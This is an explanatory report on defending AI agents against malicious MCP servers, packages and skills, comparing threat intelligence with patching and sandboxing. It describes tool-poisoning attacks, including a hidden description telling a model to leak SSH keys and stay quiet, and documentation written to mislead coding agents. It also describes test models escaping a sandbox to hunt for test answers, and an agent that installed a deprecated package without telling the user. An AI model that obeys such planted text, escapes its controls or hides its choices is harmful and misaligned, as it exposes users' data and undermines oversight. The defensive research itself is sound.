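# Threat intelligence on the AI agent supply chain: identifying malicious servers, packages and skills before connection

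## What an agent connects to and how it can be hostile

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and the surrounding software does it, for example by reading files, running commands, querying databases or sending email. An agent gains new abilities by connecting to software and instructions that other people publish, which make up its supply chain. Most of these publishers are strangers to the user, and a few of them publish in order to steal. Threat intelligence here means identifying which parts of the supply chain someone built or altered to do harm, and who did it, before the agent connects to those parts.

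Janus and Simpson (2026), in *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk*, describe an agent as an ordinary software package except that its logic is largely inferred. Much of what it does comes from text the model reads while running, rather than from code a developer fixed in advance. So an attacker can target an agent by getting it to run hostile code or read hostile text.

### The artifacts

An artifact is anything an agent connects to or installs. Types of artifact differ in where they run and how much an outsider can check.

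Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common standard to replace the custom connection that each new data source had needed (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools (functions the model can call) and sometimes data and ready-made prompts. The application that contains the agent, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is the host. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries, the catalogues where users look for servers. By July 2026 the MCP software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), though such counts usually include a lot of automated traffic and are a poor guide to the number of users.

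A local MCP server runs on the user's machine, and a remote one runs on its operator's. The remote server is safer in one way, because it cannot simply open the user's files. But it receives whatever the agent sends, and outsiders cannot read its code. It can also attack the host directly. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a server that supplies a malicious login address, which the client opens without checking and executes as code.

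Skills came later, in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions for a task, named SKILL.md, and often scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares it to an onboarding guide for a new hire. By June 2026, ClawHub, one of the largest skill registries, had over 70,000 skills for the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, according to Janus and Simpson. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill, and skills carry no cryptographic signature to prove who wrote them.

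The other types are older than agents. Packages are bundles of code from public collections such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), and many local MCP servers are distributed as packages. Model files hold the numerical weights of a trained model. Extensions add features, including AI assistants, to a code editor or a browser.

| Artifact | What runs, and where | With whose permissions | What an analyst can read beforehand |
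|---|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | A program on the user's machine | The user's, unless the host confines it | The start-up command, the code and the tool descriptions |
| Remote MCP server | A program on the operator's machine | The operator's, plus any access to accounts that the user grants | Tool descriptions and sample answers, but no code |
| Skill | Instructions that the model follows and scripts that the agent runs | The agent's | Every file in the folder, but not what the instructions fetch later |
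| Package | Code on the installing machine, in some cases during installation itself | The installing user's | The published archive and the packages it depends on |
| Model file | Weights that another program loads; some formats can also carry code | The loading program's | The format and any embedded code; the weights reveal little |
| Editor extension | Code alongside the editor | The editor's, which are normally the user's | The extension's files |
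| Browser extension | Code inside the browser | Those the user grants, often including access to every page | The requested permissions and the extension's files |

Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save a model, lets a model file include instructions that the loading program executes. The newer safetensors format removes that danger by storing only the weights and a description of them. Someone may still have trained the model to misbehave, though, and no one can reliably detect that by inspecting the weights.

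### One connection, step by step

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, wrote out the workflow of an agent that uses MCP and marked where each kind of attack begins. With the protocol's later changes worked in, the sequence for a local server runs like this:

1. The user finds the server in a registry or on GitHub. Many registries are only indexes, with links to code that sits elsewhere. Nothing has run yet, but the listing can already be false. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a hostile server with the name "official-paypal-server", next to PayPal's real one.
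2. The user copies a short block of text from the server's page into the host's configuration file. For a remote server the block contains a web address. For a local one it contains a command, and the command can itself be the weapon: the protocol's security guidance shows one that starts a server and then uploads the user's private SSH key, the file that opens the user's other machines. Some hosts offer a one-click button for this step. A proposal to the Model Context Protocol project warned that such buttons can run a command the user has never seen, and the guidance now requires hosts to display the exact command and ask first.
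3. The host runs the command. Typically this downloads a package and starts it, and harm can begin at once, because the server's start-up code runs before the user has asked for anything. Most hosts repeat this step at every launch without asking again, and may fetch a newer version than the one the user looked at.
4. The host asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in plain language and a specification of the inputs. (Before July 2026 a compulsory handshake came first. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed it.)
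5. The host places these descriptions in the model's context, the text that the model reads before answering, together with the descriptions from every other connected server. From here on, hostile text can act on the model, even if it never calls the tool in question.
6. The user makes a request, and the model picks a tool and fills in its inputs. By default the host asks the user to confirm, though many hosts let users switch that off. The tool's code then runs, with the model's inputs in hand, and its output goes back into the context, where it can carry further instructions.

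For threat intelligence, a local server counts as connected at step 3, and a remote server when the host first sends a request to its address. An analyst who wants to warn the user has to finish the analysis by then.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It does not specify how a client should decide which servers to trust.

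Skills, by contrast, load in stages. According to Anthropic, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its context at start-up, reads the full SKILL.md only when a task seems to call for it, and opens the remaining files only as needed. It can also run a bundled script without reading it. This saves context space, but a hostile script may run without the model having had a chance to inspect it.

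### Hostile code and hostile instructions

The payload is the part of an artifact that does the harm. Kaspersky, a security company, built an example of a code payload for a lab demonstration published on its research site Securelist. Its MCP server, devtools-assistant, came as a Python package with three tools that analysed a project, checked its configuration and suggested improvements. The tools gave plausible answers, but whenever the model called one, it also ran a hidden module that searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The module took up to the first 100 KB of each file and sent it to an address resembling GitHub's.

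The standard example of hostile instructions is a tool that adds two numbers. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave this tool a description with a hidden block of text, which told the model to read the user's private SSH key and the host's configuration file first and to pass their contents along in an extra input named "sidenote". The block also told the model to keep quiet about this and to talk about the mathematics of addition instead. The agent in Cursor complied. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but its dialog box didn't show the key. The tool's code consisted of a single line that returned the sum, so a reviewer who checked only the code would have found nothing wrong with it. (A real attacker would also need the server to keep or forward the sidenote, which takes very little code, and none that anyone can see if the server is remote.)

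Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning". The attacker hides malicious instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user normally doesn't. In a second experiment, the company connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a hostile one with another tool for adding numbers. The company wrote in the adding tool's description that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. The agent then sent the user's email to that address through the trusted server.

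The programmer Simon Willison explains the weakness by saying that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". The tests below show that this slightly overstates the problem, but it has persisted beyond the models of 2025. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) reports a June 30, 2026 warning from Microsoft's incident responders that poisoned tool descriptions can steer agents into leaking data through tool calls the user has approved.

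Skills blur the line between code and instructions. Janus and Simpson point out that OpenClaw does nearly everything through one general tool that executes shell commands. A skill's author can therefore write a command directly into the instructions. An instruction in SKILL.md to download and run a file is text, but it has the same effect as a program.

### The parts of a malicious server

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the attacks a malicious MCP server can carry out into twelve classes, based on which of six server components holds the payload. Server metadata, configuration and start-up code account for one class each. Tools, resources (data that the server supplies) and prompts (templates that the user can pick) account for three each, because an attacker can corrupt their descriptions, code or output.

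| Component | Classes | Example | Where it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server metadata | 1 | A name that imitates an official server | Steps 1 and 5 |
| Configuration | 1 | A start-up command that opens the whole disk to the server | Step 3 |
| Start-up code | 1 | A backdoor that launches with the server | Step 3 |
| Tools | 3 | Output that tells the agent to email the user's memo to a stranger | Step 5 for descriptions, step 6 for code and output |
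| Resources | 3 | A system log with an added note that all its security problems are already solved | When the user or host adds the resource |
| Prompts | 3 | A code-review template that ends by asking for approval in every case | When the user picks the prompt |

Zhao and colleagues built one server for each of the twelve classes and tested ten of them in combinations of three hosts and five models, 15 times per combination. Six classes succeeded every time on every host that supported the feature: hostile configuration, start-up code, tool code, resource code, prompt code and tool output. Of these, only tool output depends on misleading the model. The hosts ran the servers' code without checking that it did what it was supposed to do.

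Attacks that rely on persuading the model were less consistent. GPT-4o never followed the poisoned tool description in trials inside Cursor, but followed it in every trial inside fast-agent, a plainer open-source host. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions that a host sends to the model), the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. The success rate of attacks using poisoned prompt output ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the combination.

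The models date from mid-2025, so the rates for text attacks are probably out of date, and surprising demonstrations from that period shouldn't be read as measurements of current agents. The rates for code attacks should hold up better because they depend on what the host lets a program do, which a more careful model doesn't change unless someone has it read the code first. One variant in the taxonomy, in which a server gets the user's model to do free work for it, should eventually stop working. It relies on sampling, a feature that the protocol deprecated in July 2026 but that still works for now.

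### The terms of threat intelligence

An artifact is malicious if someone built or altered it to harm the user, and vulnerable if it is harmful by mistake. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, was vulnerable. Kaspersky recounts how researchers used a crafted bug report to make it leak data from private repositories. Such flaws are common. Li and Gao's scanning tool found 833 servers with exploitable flaws in four of their registries, compared with 18 that had suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. The tool didn't look for deliberately hostile code, so the 18 is not a count of malicious servers.

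The remaining terms are easiest to see on a case. Suppose that a criminal, and not Kaspersky, had published devtools-assistant.

An indicator is an observable trace that helps others recognise the threat. Here the indicators would include the false GitHub address, the publisher's account and the hash of the package file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's exact contents. The hash no longer matches if even one byte of the file changes, but the address may stay useful across many versions.

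A verdict is a judgement that a given version of an artifact is malicious, suspicious or not known to be either. A version with the last verdict isn't necessarily safe, because it may never have been examined.

If an analyst then found four more packages, under other publishers' names, that sent stolen files to the same address, the analyst might conclude that the same people ran all five. An operation is a set of artifacts, accounts and infrastructure that analysts judge, from evidence like this, to be under common control.

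Attribution is the further judgement that a particular adversary runs the operation: a named person, a criminal group, a state agency, or sometimes only "the group behind last year's thefts". The code that shows whether devtools-assistant is malicious would provide very little evidence of who runs the operation, and a user who only wants to avoid the package doesn't need to know.

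## How threat intelligence differs from patching and sandboxing

Most organisations already have two other defences against bad software. Patching replaces a version that has a known flaw with one that doesn't. Sandboxing limits the files, network addresses and system functions that software can use. Neither requires knowing whether the software's author is honest.

Patching fixes flaws in honest artifacts through updates, sandboxing limits what an artifact can reach if it misbehaves, and threat intelligence assesses whether an artifact is hostile. These problems are largely independent. A thief has good reason to keep a malicious server up to date and free of bugs, and many honest programmers neglect this maintenance.

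| | Patching | Sandboxing | Threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Reports of flaws and a list of installed versions | A policy on which files, addresses and commands the work requires | The artifact, its publisher and the infrastructure behind it |
| Timing | After someone finds the flaw and the maintainer releases a fix | While the artifact runs | Before connection, if the analysts are fast enough |
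| Output | A newer version | An action allowed or refused | A verdict on a particular version |
| Typical failure | No fix exists, or nobody installs it | The harm stays within the policy, or the sandbox itself has a flaw | The verdict is wrong, late or missing |

(Analysts also run suspicious artifacts in a sandbox to watch what they do. That is a way of reaching a verdict. Here sandboxing means confining an artifact in everyday use.)

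### An honest server with a flaw

Patching works best when one update blocks many attackers at once. In September 2026, the official Python kit for building MCP software turned out to have a flaw that let a malicious server redirect a login exchange and steal the user's credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Installing the fix protects users from this attack by any malicious server, including those that no analyst has found, though the same servers can still try other attacks.

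Installing an update doesn't always fix a flaw. On October 20, 2026, the MCP project published five warnings about its TypeScript SDK. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that for three of them, the new version changes nothing until the developer also edits the code or a setting. One of these three flaws could send one client's answers to a different client, and another made servers accept access tokens meant for a different service. The flaws affect software that communicates over the web, not the local servers that most people use with Claude Code or Cursor. Still, an updated version number doesn't prove that a flaw is fixed, and the user of a remote server usually can't see the version number.

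Mittwald, a German web host, ran a remote MCP server that let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. An attacker first tested a flaw in it on October 21, 2026, then spent several days registering test accounts and behaving like an ordinary customer. On October 27 he opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later, according to the timeline in David's *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (2026). Mittwald took eight days to notice and counted 56 compromised customer projects, as Martin reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (2026).

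The attacker read session tokens, which a service issues after a successful login. Anyone who holds a token doesn't need the password or the second factor. Each stolen token gave the attacker access to every project the customer could open.

Threat intelligence would correctly have found no malice in the server, because Mittwald was a real company that had built it for its own customers. The repair was up to Mittwald, which switched the server off on November 4, revoked all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys. Customers could only clean up, by deleting SSH keys they didn't recognise and replacing any passwords for other services stored in their projects.

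On November 13 the server was still offline. Mittwald had not disclosed what the flaw was or whether it was in the company's own code or a shared MCP library, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*. If it was in the library, other operators may have the same flaw. Patching a flaw also doesn't stop the attackers who used it from trying another. On the night before November 12, they returned through a different flaw in the company's website, though Mittwald found no sign that they reached its internal systems.

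A sandbox on the customer's computer wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker took the tokens from Mittwald's side. A token with fewer permissions would have helped, and Cornelißen advises users of similar connections to check whether the provider can restrict a token to individual projects or to read-only access. This applies the idea of sandboxing to a remote account, by assuming that the server will fail some day and limiting the damage.

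### Servers that nobody will patch

Some legitimate servers have known flaws and no one to fix them. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a study by Glow Labs, a security company's research group. Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, meaning one that its maintainers have abandoned. In 98% of these sessions, the agent had apparently taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The 98% doesn't show how often agents choose deprecated servers, because Glow Labs looked only at sessions where one came up. In one example, the agent chose an old Anthropic sample server from an archived repository over the server that GitHub itself maintains. The repository carries a notice that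 it will receive no security updates.

Glow Labs calls the pattern MCPhantom and found it with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Glow Labs also found four high-severity flaws in the old sample servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent drive a web browser. Hostile text that the agent reads can make the agent start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The user has approved only web browsing, but the host applies that approval to the whole tool and allows the command.

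The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. They said they would look into marking the package as deprecated on npm, which would warn users but not prevent installation. A warning may have little effect on agents. In one session, the agent looked up the package, learned that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user.

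The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. Automated traffic probably inflates that figure, and not all of the packages have a serious flaw. Glow Labs had seen no one exploit the four flaws, but attackers still could.

The usual tools for managing flaws don't detect the problem. A dependency scanner reads the file that lists a project's packages, but these servers start through npx, a command that downloads a package and runs it, so they aren't listed there. Software that monitors the machine for attacks records a trusted program fetching a public package, which is routine.

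A verdict doesn't help with the Puppeteer server, because the correct one, "not known to be malicious", doesn't reflect the danger. The best remedy is to switch to a maintained server. Nadav Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that the makers of hosts could refuse deprecated servers, but adds that this works only if all of them do. Sandboxing is the right defence for anyone who keeps the old server, because an attacker who can start any program gains much less if the program can't read the user's keys. The sandbox would have to allow fairly broad network access, though, since a browser that can reach only a few sites is of little use.

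### Theft within the access the user granted

The package postmark-mcp shows what the other two defences miss. It was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service that had no part in making it. According to Koi, the security company that exposed it in September 2025, the publisher copied the code of Postmark's official server from GitHub and uploaded it to npm under the same name. The first fifteen or so versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put a hidden recipient on every email the agent sent, including password resets and invoices. The recipient's address was at a domain that seems to have belonged to the publisher. Koi calls the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

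Koi sells a gateway that blocks such packages, and its estimate of the damage is a guess. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that a fifth were in active use, which makes 300 organisations, and arrives at 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. It also describes a tool that could win users' trust over months. Other accounts suggest less damage over a shorter period. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the first publication to September 15, 2025, and the malicious version to two days later. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total at a little over 1,643 downloads. That total fits Koi's weekly figure only if the package was available for a week or two, rather than months. Some of the downloads were probably automated, so the number of victims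 may have been quite low.

There was nothing to patch, because the author had added the line deliberately and wasn't going to release a correction. Users who followed the standard advice to update promptly installed the payload and exposed their email, which would have stayed private on version 1.0.15.

A sandbox would have had little to block. The server's job was to pass emails to Postmark, so any workable policy had to allow that connection, and the hidden recipient was one more field in a permitted request. Postmark's machines then delivered the copy, so the user's computer never had to contact the thief's domain, and a rule against connecting to unknown addresses would not have stopped it. A filter that read each outgoing message and rejected unfamiliar recipients could have stopped the theft, but someone would have had to think of that rule in advance, and an email tool has to write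 to unfamiliar recipients fairly often.

Knowing what the package was, however, would have been enough. One line of readable code exposed it, and so did the publisher's identity. Paubox reports that Postmark later said it had no affiliation with the package, and anyone who had asked the company beforehand could presumably have learned this.

Threat intelligence was still late for some users. Koi writes that its software flagged version 1.0.16 as soon as the behaviour changed, but a public record of the package appeared only on September 26, nine days after the malicious version. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. This stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying emails until their users removed them.

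### Records of flaws and records of malice

Defenders use different kinds of records to share information about flaws and about malicious packages, and an automatic check can be no more reliable than the records it reads.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program assigns identifying numbers to publicly known flaws. *CVE-2026-55608*, reproduced by Croatia's national security team, CERT.hr, is a typical entry. It concerns n8n-MCP, a legitimate server that connects assistants to the automation tool n8n. When several customers shared one installation, a logged-in customer could read or delete backups left over from an earlier single-customer set-up. The entry lists a severity of 4.2 out of 10 and version 2.57.4 as the fix, so an administrator can see how urgent the problem is and what to install.

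OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source packages, lists postmark-mcp as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The record comes from a collection of malicious packages maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. According to its one-sentence description, the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16 and leaks email through hidden copies. The record marks 1.0.16 as the first affected version and lists no fixed version, so a scanner treats every later version as malicious too.

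It contains no severity score either. A severity score estimates how easily an outsider could exploit a flaw and how much they would gain, and neither estimate is much use when the software steals from its user in normal operation. The only sensible response is to remove the package and replace any passwords that passed through it.

The OSV record doesn't cover version 1.0.15, which was harmless but came from the same publisher, so a scanner that relies only on the record would let a user install it. The record also omits the indicators, so an analyst looking for other packages by the same person would have to start with Koi's report, which gives the thief's email address and domain.

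The division between the two kinds of record isn't strict, because attackers sometimes alter legitimate products. In 2024 the CVE program assigned CVE-2024-3094 to a backdoor planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Users could go back to a clean version from a project they had reason to trust. Users of the postmark-mcp package had no honest maintainer to go back to, and the package's OSV record lists no CVE number.

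The four flaws that Glow Labs found have no CVE numbers, and the record for postmark-mcp lists none either. An automated scanner that checks only CVE entries would therefore pass both the abandoned Puppeteer server and postmark-mcp, which stole emails.

### The case for sandboxing

The best argument for sandboxing is that it works on artifacts nobody has examined, which is probably most of them. NVIDIA (2026) makes this argument by comparing agents to the web. In the 1990s, a web page could infect the computer that opened it. The web became safe enough for banking and shopping after browsers started isolating each page, without every web developer having to be honest. NVIDIA wants the same approach for agents.

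NVIDIA's proposal is the Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on September 28, 2026. Its main component is OpenShell, an open-source program that runs each agent in a sandbox and records what it does. An optional second component, Sentry, watches the agent from a separate processor and can quarantine it within milliseconds, NVIDIA says. More than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, according to *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

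OpenShell's file rules confine an agent to the folders that the policy lists, and nobody can loosen them once the sandbox is running. Its network rules block connections to unapproved addresses, and an administrator can change these at any time. Its process rules stop a program from acquiring administrator rights, according to NVIDIA's overview. OpenShell enforces all these rules from outside the agent's own process, so a model that follows hostile instructions can't override them. NVIDIA says the limits on files and network access also apply to any further programs that the agent starts, so they cover a local MCP server that starts inside the sandbox.

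A well-configured sandbox would protect the user from ordinary theft even if no one had identified the server as malicious. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that pose as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows machines, they launch an infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, session tokens and wallet data, before the agent makes its first tool call. A safeguard that inspects tool calls would come too late. A sandbox around the server's process applies from the first instruction, and if configured well, it would stop the infostealer from reading passwords or sending them anywhere. It would also protect the user from Kaspersky's demonstration server, devtools-assistant.

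Much of a sandbox's protection depends on its configuration. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists the default for each control and the risk of relaxing it. People relax these controls because an agent that can reach nothing can't do much work. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service Slack so that users can approve or refuse an agent's requests for more access. To decide, a user needs to know what the access is for, and so must again judge whether the artifact is honest.

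### What the policy lets in

One of NVIDIA's example policies allows pip, the standard installer for Python packages, to connect to PyPI, and allows the Claude program to connect to GitHub. Neither program may use the other's address. This restriction is sensible, but it controls which addresses pip can reach, not which packages it downloads, and PyPI hosts both legitimate and malicious packages at the same address. OpenShell can also restrict a program to particular paths at an address, so an administrator could in principle write a rule that admits only certain packages, but someone would still have to decide which ones to allow.

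Mario Vuksan's reply to NVIDIA, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), centres on the argument that a policy engine can confirm that an agent has permission to install a package, but not that the package matches its description. To confirm that, someone has to inspect the artifact before the agent accesses it. Vuksan works for ReversingLabs, which sells this kind of inspection and is a partner in NVIDIA's platform, so he has a commercial interest in the gap he describes. But the gap is real, and NVIDIA's own head of security, Saša Zdjelar, had written a week before the launch that teams must check the source and integrity of the tools, skills and packages their agents use.

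Vuksan also mentions a case in which harm could spread beyond the sandbox through the agent's work. In a campaign that ReversingLabs calls PromptMink, the attackers wrote documentation for their packages that was meant to convince AI coding assistants more than human programmers. A coding agent based on Claude Opus added one of the malicious packages to a cryptocurrency trading project. A sandbox could have protected the agent's machine, but the package was now part of the project and would run wherever developers and users ran the project.

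His most prominent example supports his argument less well. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models in a closed environment, with their usual refusals deliberately weakened. The models could fetch the packages they needed through a proxy, or go-between. They used a previously unknown flaw in this proxy to reach the open internet, then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed the incident five days later.

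According to Vuksan, the models escaped through a flaw in a legitimate component, and he mentions no malicious package that helped them. Inspecting packages for malice would therefore not have prevented the escape, and neither would patching, since nobody had known about the flaw. The incident is better evidence for adding a second barrier that holds when the first one breaks. NVIDIA makes that argument for Sentry and cites recent escapes from test environments as a reason for building the platform. The incident does support Vuksan's narrower point that a sandbox is weakest at the opening through which packages come in. An agent that installs its own tools needs that opening.

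### Which defence covers which failure

| Failure | Patching | Sandboxing | Threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest artifact with a flaw, fix available (n8n-MCP) | Removes the flaw | Limits the damage until the update | No help |
| Honest artifact with a flaw, no maintainer (the Puppeteer server) | No fix to install | Limits the damage | No help, since the artifact isn't malicious |
| Honest remote server with a flaw (Mittwald) | Only the operator can do it | Helps only as a limit on what the token opens | No help |
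| Hostile artifact that reaches beyond its task (the fake exchange tools) | No help | Blocks most of the theft if well configured | Prevents the connection if the verdict comes in time |
| Hostile artifact that stays within its task (postmark-mcp) | No help, and an update can deliver the payload | Very little | Prevents the connection if the verdict comes in time |
| Flaw in the sandbox itself (the package proxy at OpenAI) | Works once someone knows of the flaw | Needs a second, independent barrier | No help |

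Sandboxing protects against the widest range of threats, and an organisation that could use only one of the three for its agents should probably choose it. Threat intelligence is hard to replace in one kind of case, where an artifact does harm using the access it needs to do its job. Tools that handle email, payments, cloud accounts or source code can do this, and they are among the most useful tools to connect to an agent. A sandbox can't easily make up for a missing verdict on these tools, and analysts can reach a verdict only on artifacts they have found.

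## Finding servers, packages and skills to examine

Nobody has a complete list of the servers, packages and skills that an agent can connect to. Analysts compile their own lists from registries, code hosts, internet scans and reports of earlier attacks. Each source misses different ones.

### Crawling registries

The obvious place to start is a registry's own catalogue. Some registries let programs request entries in bulk through an API. For others, a crawler has to load each web page and extract the details. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a crawler with a separate module for each of six registries and ran it between July 26 and September 12, 2025. They had to deal with request limits, CAPTCHAs and caps on the number of search results.

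The standard way around a cap on results is to enumerate by prefix. Suppose a registry returns at most 100 results per search. The crawler searches for names that begin with "a". If it gets exactly 100 results, there are probably more, so it searches for "aa", "ab" and so on until every search returns fewer than 100. Together, these searches cover the whole catalogue, provided that the registry matches the beginnings of names and omits no entries from its results. Guo, Hao and colleagues used a looser version, in which they varied their keywords and spread the searches over several internet addresses. They collected 18% more entries than a crawl without these measures.

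Package collections pose a different problem because most packages have nothing to do with agents. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched npm for the keyword "mcp" and went through PyPI's full list of package names for ones that looked related. Both searches miss packages whose authors avoid such words.

A crawl also goes out of date quickly. By one account, postmark-mcp turned malicious two days after it first appeared, so a weekly crawl could easily have recorded only the harmless versions. PolicyLayer, a company that publishes risk grades for MCP servers, says it checks npm for new versions every ten minutes and PyPI and GitHub every hour. It has records on 32,000 servers.

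Some analysts examine artifacts that other people submit. VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through many antivirus engines, receives skills from people who want them checked. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 of these submissions. Submissions can include files that no registry lists, but analysts see a file only if someone who has it submits it.

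### Scanning the internet for live servers

A remote MCP server can run without being listed in any registry. It also has no fixed port, so an analyst can't find such servers just by scanning one port on every machine.

Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources. He searched the public log of encryption certificates for hostnames containing "mcp". He also used Censys, FOFA and Shodan, companies that continually contact machines across the internet and record the replies. He took further addresses from registries, package collections, Hugging Face and the README files of GitHub projects.

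Most candidates turned out not to be usable MCP servers. Padilla's program sent each address the opening message of the MCP handshake and counted the server only if the reply gave a protocol version and a list of capabilities. On July 21, 2026, this left 464 confirmed servers out of 3,948 candidates. Servers that demand a login before they answer anything dropped out at this stage. (With the handshake now gone from the protocol, anyone repeating the scan needs another test for servers that support only the new version.)

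Over four runs in July, Padilla confirmed 640 different servers. Of the 464 servers from July 21, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers on July 24. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as previews and test runs, and to developers' laptops going offline.

The 41.6% probably overstates how many servers had permanently disappeared. Only 25 of the servers in the July 24 run had not appeared in the previous run. If servers kept disappearing and appearing at those rates, the confirmed total would soon fall from 464 to about 60, which is implausible for a growing protocol. Some of the 193 had probably just failed to answer within the scanner's ten-second limit, or came back later.

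An analyst should save a server's tool descriptions and replies at first contact, because the server may be gone by the next attempt. Its disappearance doesn't show that anyone shut it down. Padilla warns that the same code may reappear at a new address, with nothing to connect it to the earlier finding.

### Starting from known cases

Crawls and scans produce long lists of mostly harmless artifacts. An analyst looking for malicious ones can find them faster by starting with those that others have already exposed.

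To build a collection of skills for testing scanners, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026, *MalSkillBench*) read security blogs, vendors' warnings and lists of incidents, and noted every skill name, repository address and account. They then crawled ClawHub and its mirrors for those skills and others from the same accounts, and widened the search to skills with similar tags and topics. Two researchers read the code and instructions of each skill before it entered the collection. They ended up with 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts.

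Registries often remove a skill soon after someone exposes it, so many of the named skills were no longer available there. The researchers looked for these in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code. Git records each change as a commit, and a commit that deletes a file leaves the earlier commits in place. The researchers listed every commit that had changed a removed skill's files and rebuilt the skill as it stood after each one. They then compared these versions with the original disclosure, by commit hash, code snippet or description of the behaviour, to find the version it reported. The latest version isn't always the right one, since the skill's author may have removed the malicious content after the exposure.

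This works only while the repository exists with its history intact. If the owner deletes it or rewrites the history, an analyst needs a copy that someone else made beforehand.

The collection is much less varied than its size suggests. Two accounts supplied 81% of the 703 skills, and 86.6% of the skills share one type of behaviour. Some of this probably reflects what attackers were doing, but the method of following accounts adds to it, because it is good for finding the rest of a campaign that someone has already noticed but poor for finding new ones. A scanner tuned to one campaign can therefore score very well on such a collection.

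Attackers can also change accounts, or use other people's. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) covers an investigation by AIR Security into fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills, which install an infostealer. The original account is gone, but on November 26, 2026, AIR still counted 487 public repositories that contained the same malicious kit. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of a whole repository under another account), and 20 were real developers' repositories that the attacker had altered with a stolen access token.

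A search by account would have missed nearly all of these, but a search for the payload's files finds them until the attacker changes the files. An analyst who finds a payload under a new account shouldn't assume that the account's owner put it there.

### What registries check at submission

Registries do little to examine artifacts before listing them, which leaves more for analysts to find. The official MCP Registry, which the project launched as a preview in September 2025, mainly checks identity. Each server's name starts with a GitHub account or an internet domain that the publisher must prove they control. If the server comes as a container image, a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run, the image must carry a label that matches the server's name, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. A stranger can't publish under PayPal's domain, but could still put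 "paypal" in the second half of a server's name, after their own GitHub account.

The official registry doesn't scan code. The project leaves that to package collections such as npm and to other catalogues that use the registry's data. Antanavicius, a maintainer, told Socket in 2025 that source-code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning would have to wait for later versions. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

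The project removes malware when it learns of it, along with spam and servers that don't work. It normally keeps a removed server's metadata available to programs that query the registry, which helps analysts trace what was removed. The "deleted" mark alone doesn't show that a server was malicious, because broken servers get the same mark.

*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what three of the other catalogues check. The researchers built a server with a single tool that supposedly reported the weather. A harmless function called get_weather_forecast appeared near the top of the code, but the tool called a different function, get_weather_forcast, with one "e" missing, which the researchers had hidden further down behind blank lines. This second function was a harmless stand-in for a payload. The researchers disclosed in the project's README that the server simulated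 malicious behaviour and explained how.

Smithery, MCP.so and Glama mainly asked for a name and a GitHub address when the server was submitted. All three listed it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

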